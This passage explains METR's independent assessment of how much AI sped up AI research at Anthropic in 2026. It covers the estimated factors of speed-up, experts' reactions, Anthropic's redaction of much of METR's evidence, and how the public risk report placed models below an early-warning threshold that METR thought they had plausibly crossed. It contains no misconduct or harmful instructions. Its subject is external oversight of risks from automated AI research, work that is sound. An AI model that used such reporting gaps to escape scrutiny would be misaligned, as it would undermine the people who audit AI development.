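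AI's share might also be lower for messy work. Automated research works best where a score gives quick feedback, so AI help may speed up the skills that benchmarks measure more than others. This resembles Cunningham and colleagues' case of narrow progress, and Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work at OpenAI and Google suggests the same pattern. But progress in AI research depends heavily on tasks that are easy to grade, such as making code run faster, so uneven progress could still produce a strong feedback loop.

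The evidence from other companies does not directly test METR's estimate. OpenAI's task-horizon data measure how long a task its models can finish. Neither these data nor the Google data that Naam uses show how fast each company would progress without AI. The closest comparison is the 1.4-fold estimate from all developers' models, which suggests either that Anthropic has accelerated more than the rest of the field or that Anthropic's own series of scores exaggerates the change.

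Several people who follow the subject had expected less. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that others were surprised, because the companies had been saying much the same. METR's change of mind carries some weight because METR had better evidence than the companies' public statements and no stake in the companies' success. Lorica also considered the central finding significant despite its limits.

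### The evidence Anthropic removed

Readers cannot check why METR changed its mind. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

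McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR was worried about. This concern is reasonable for technical methods but less persuasive for totals, such as how much experimental compute grew or how much Anthropic spent running AI for research, which would reveal less about how to copy the work. METR had data on algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents, two of the things that Cunningham and colleagues most needed for their calibration.

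METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Other experts might therefore have reached a different estimate if the evidence had been published.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one that METR read. The public version said that AI was not yet speeding up research "by a factor of 2". It left out the private version's central estimate, which was just below two, and even a small omission like this can matter so close to a threshold. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible.

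METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If 1.97 is the speed-up from AI alone, AI's share of the pace was already 49% in the summer. If it is the total acceleration, and AI caused 80% of it, the share was 39%.

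In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI research. Several weeks later, the public report placed them below that threshold.
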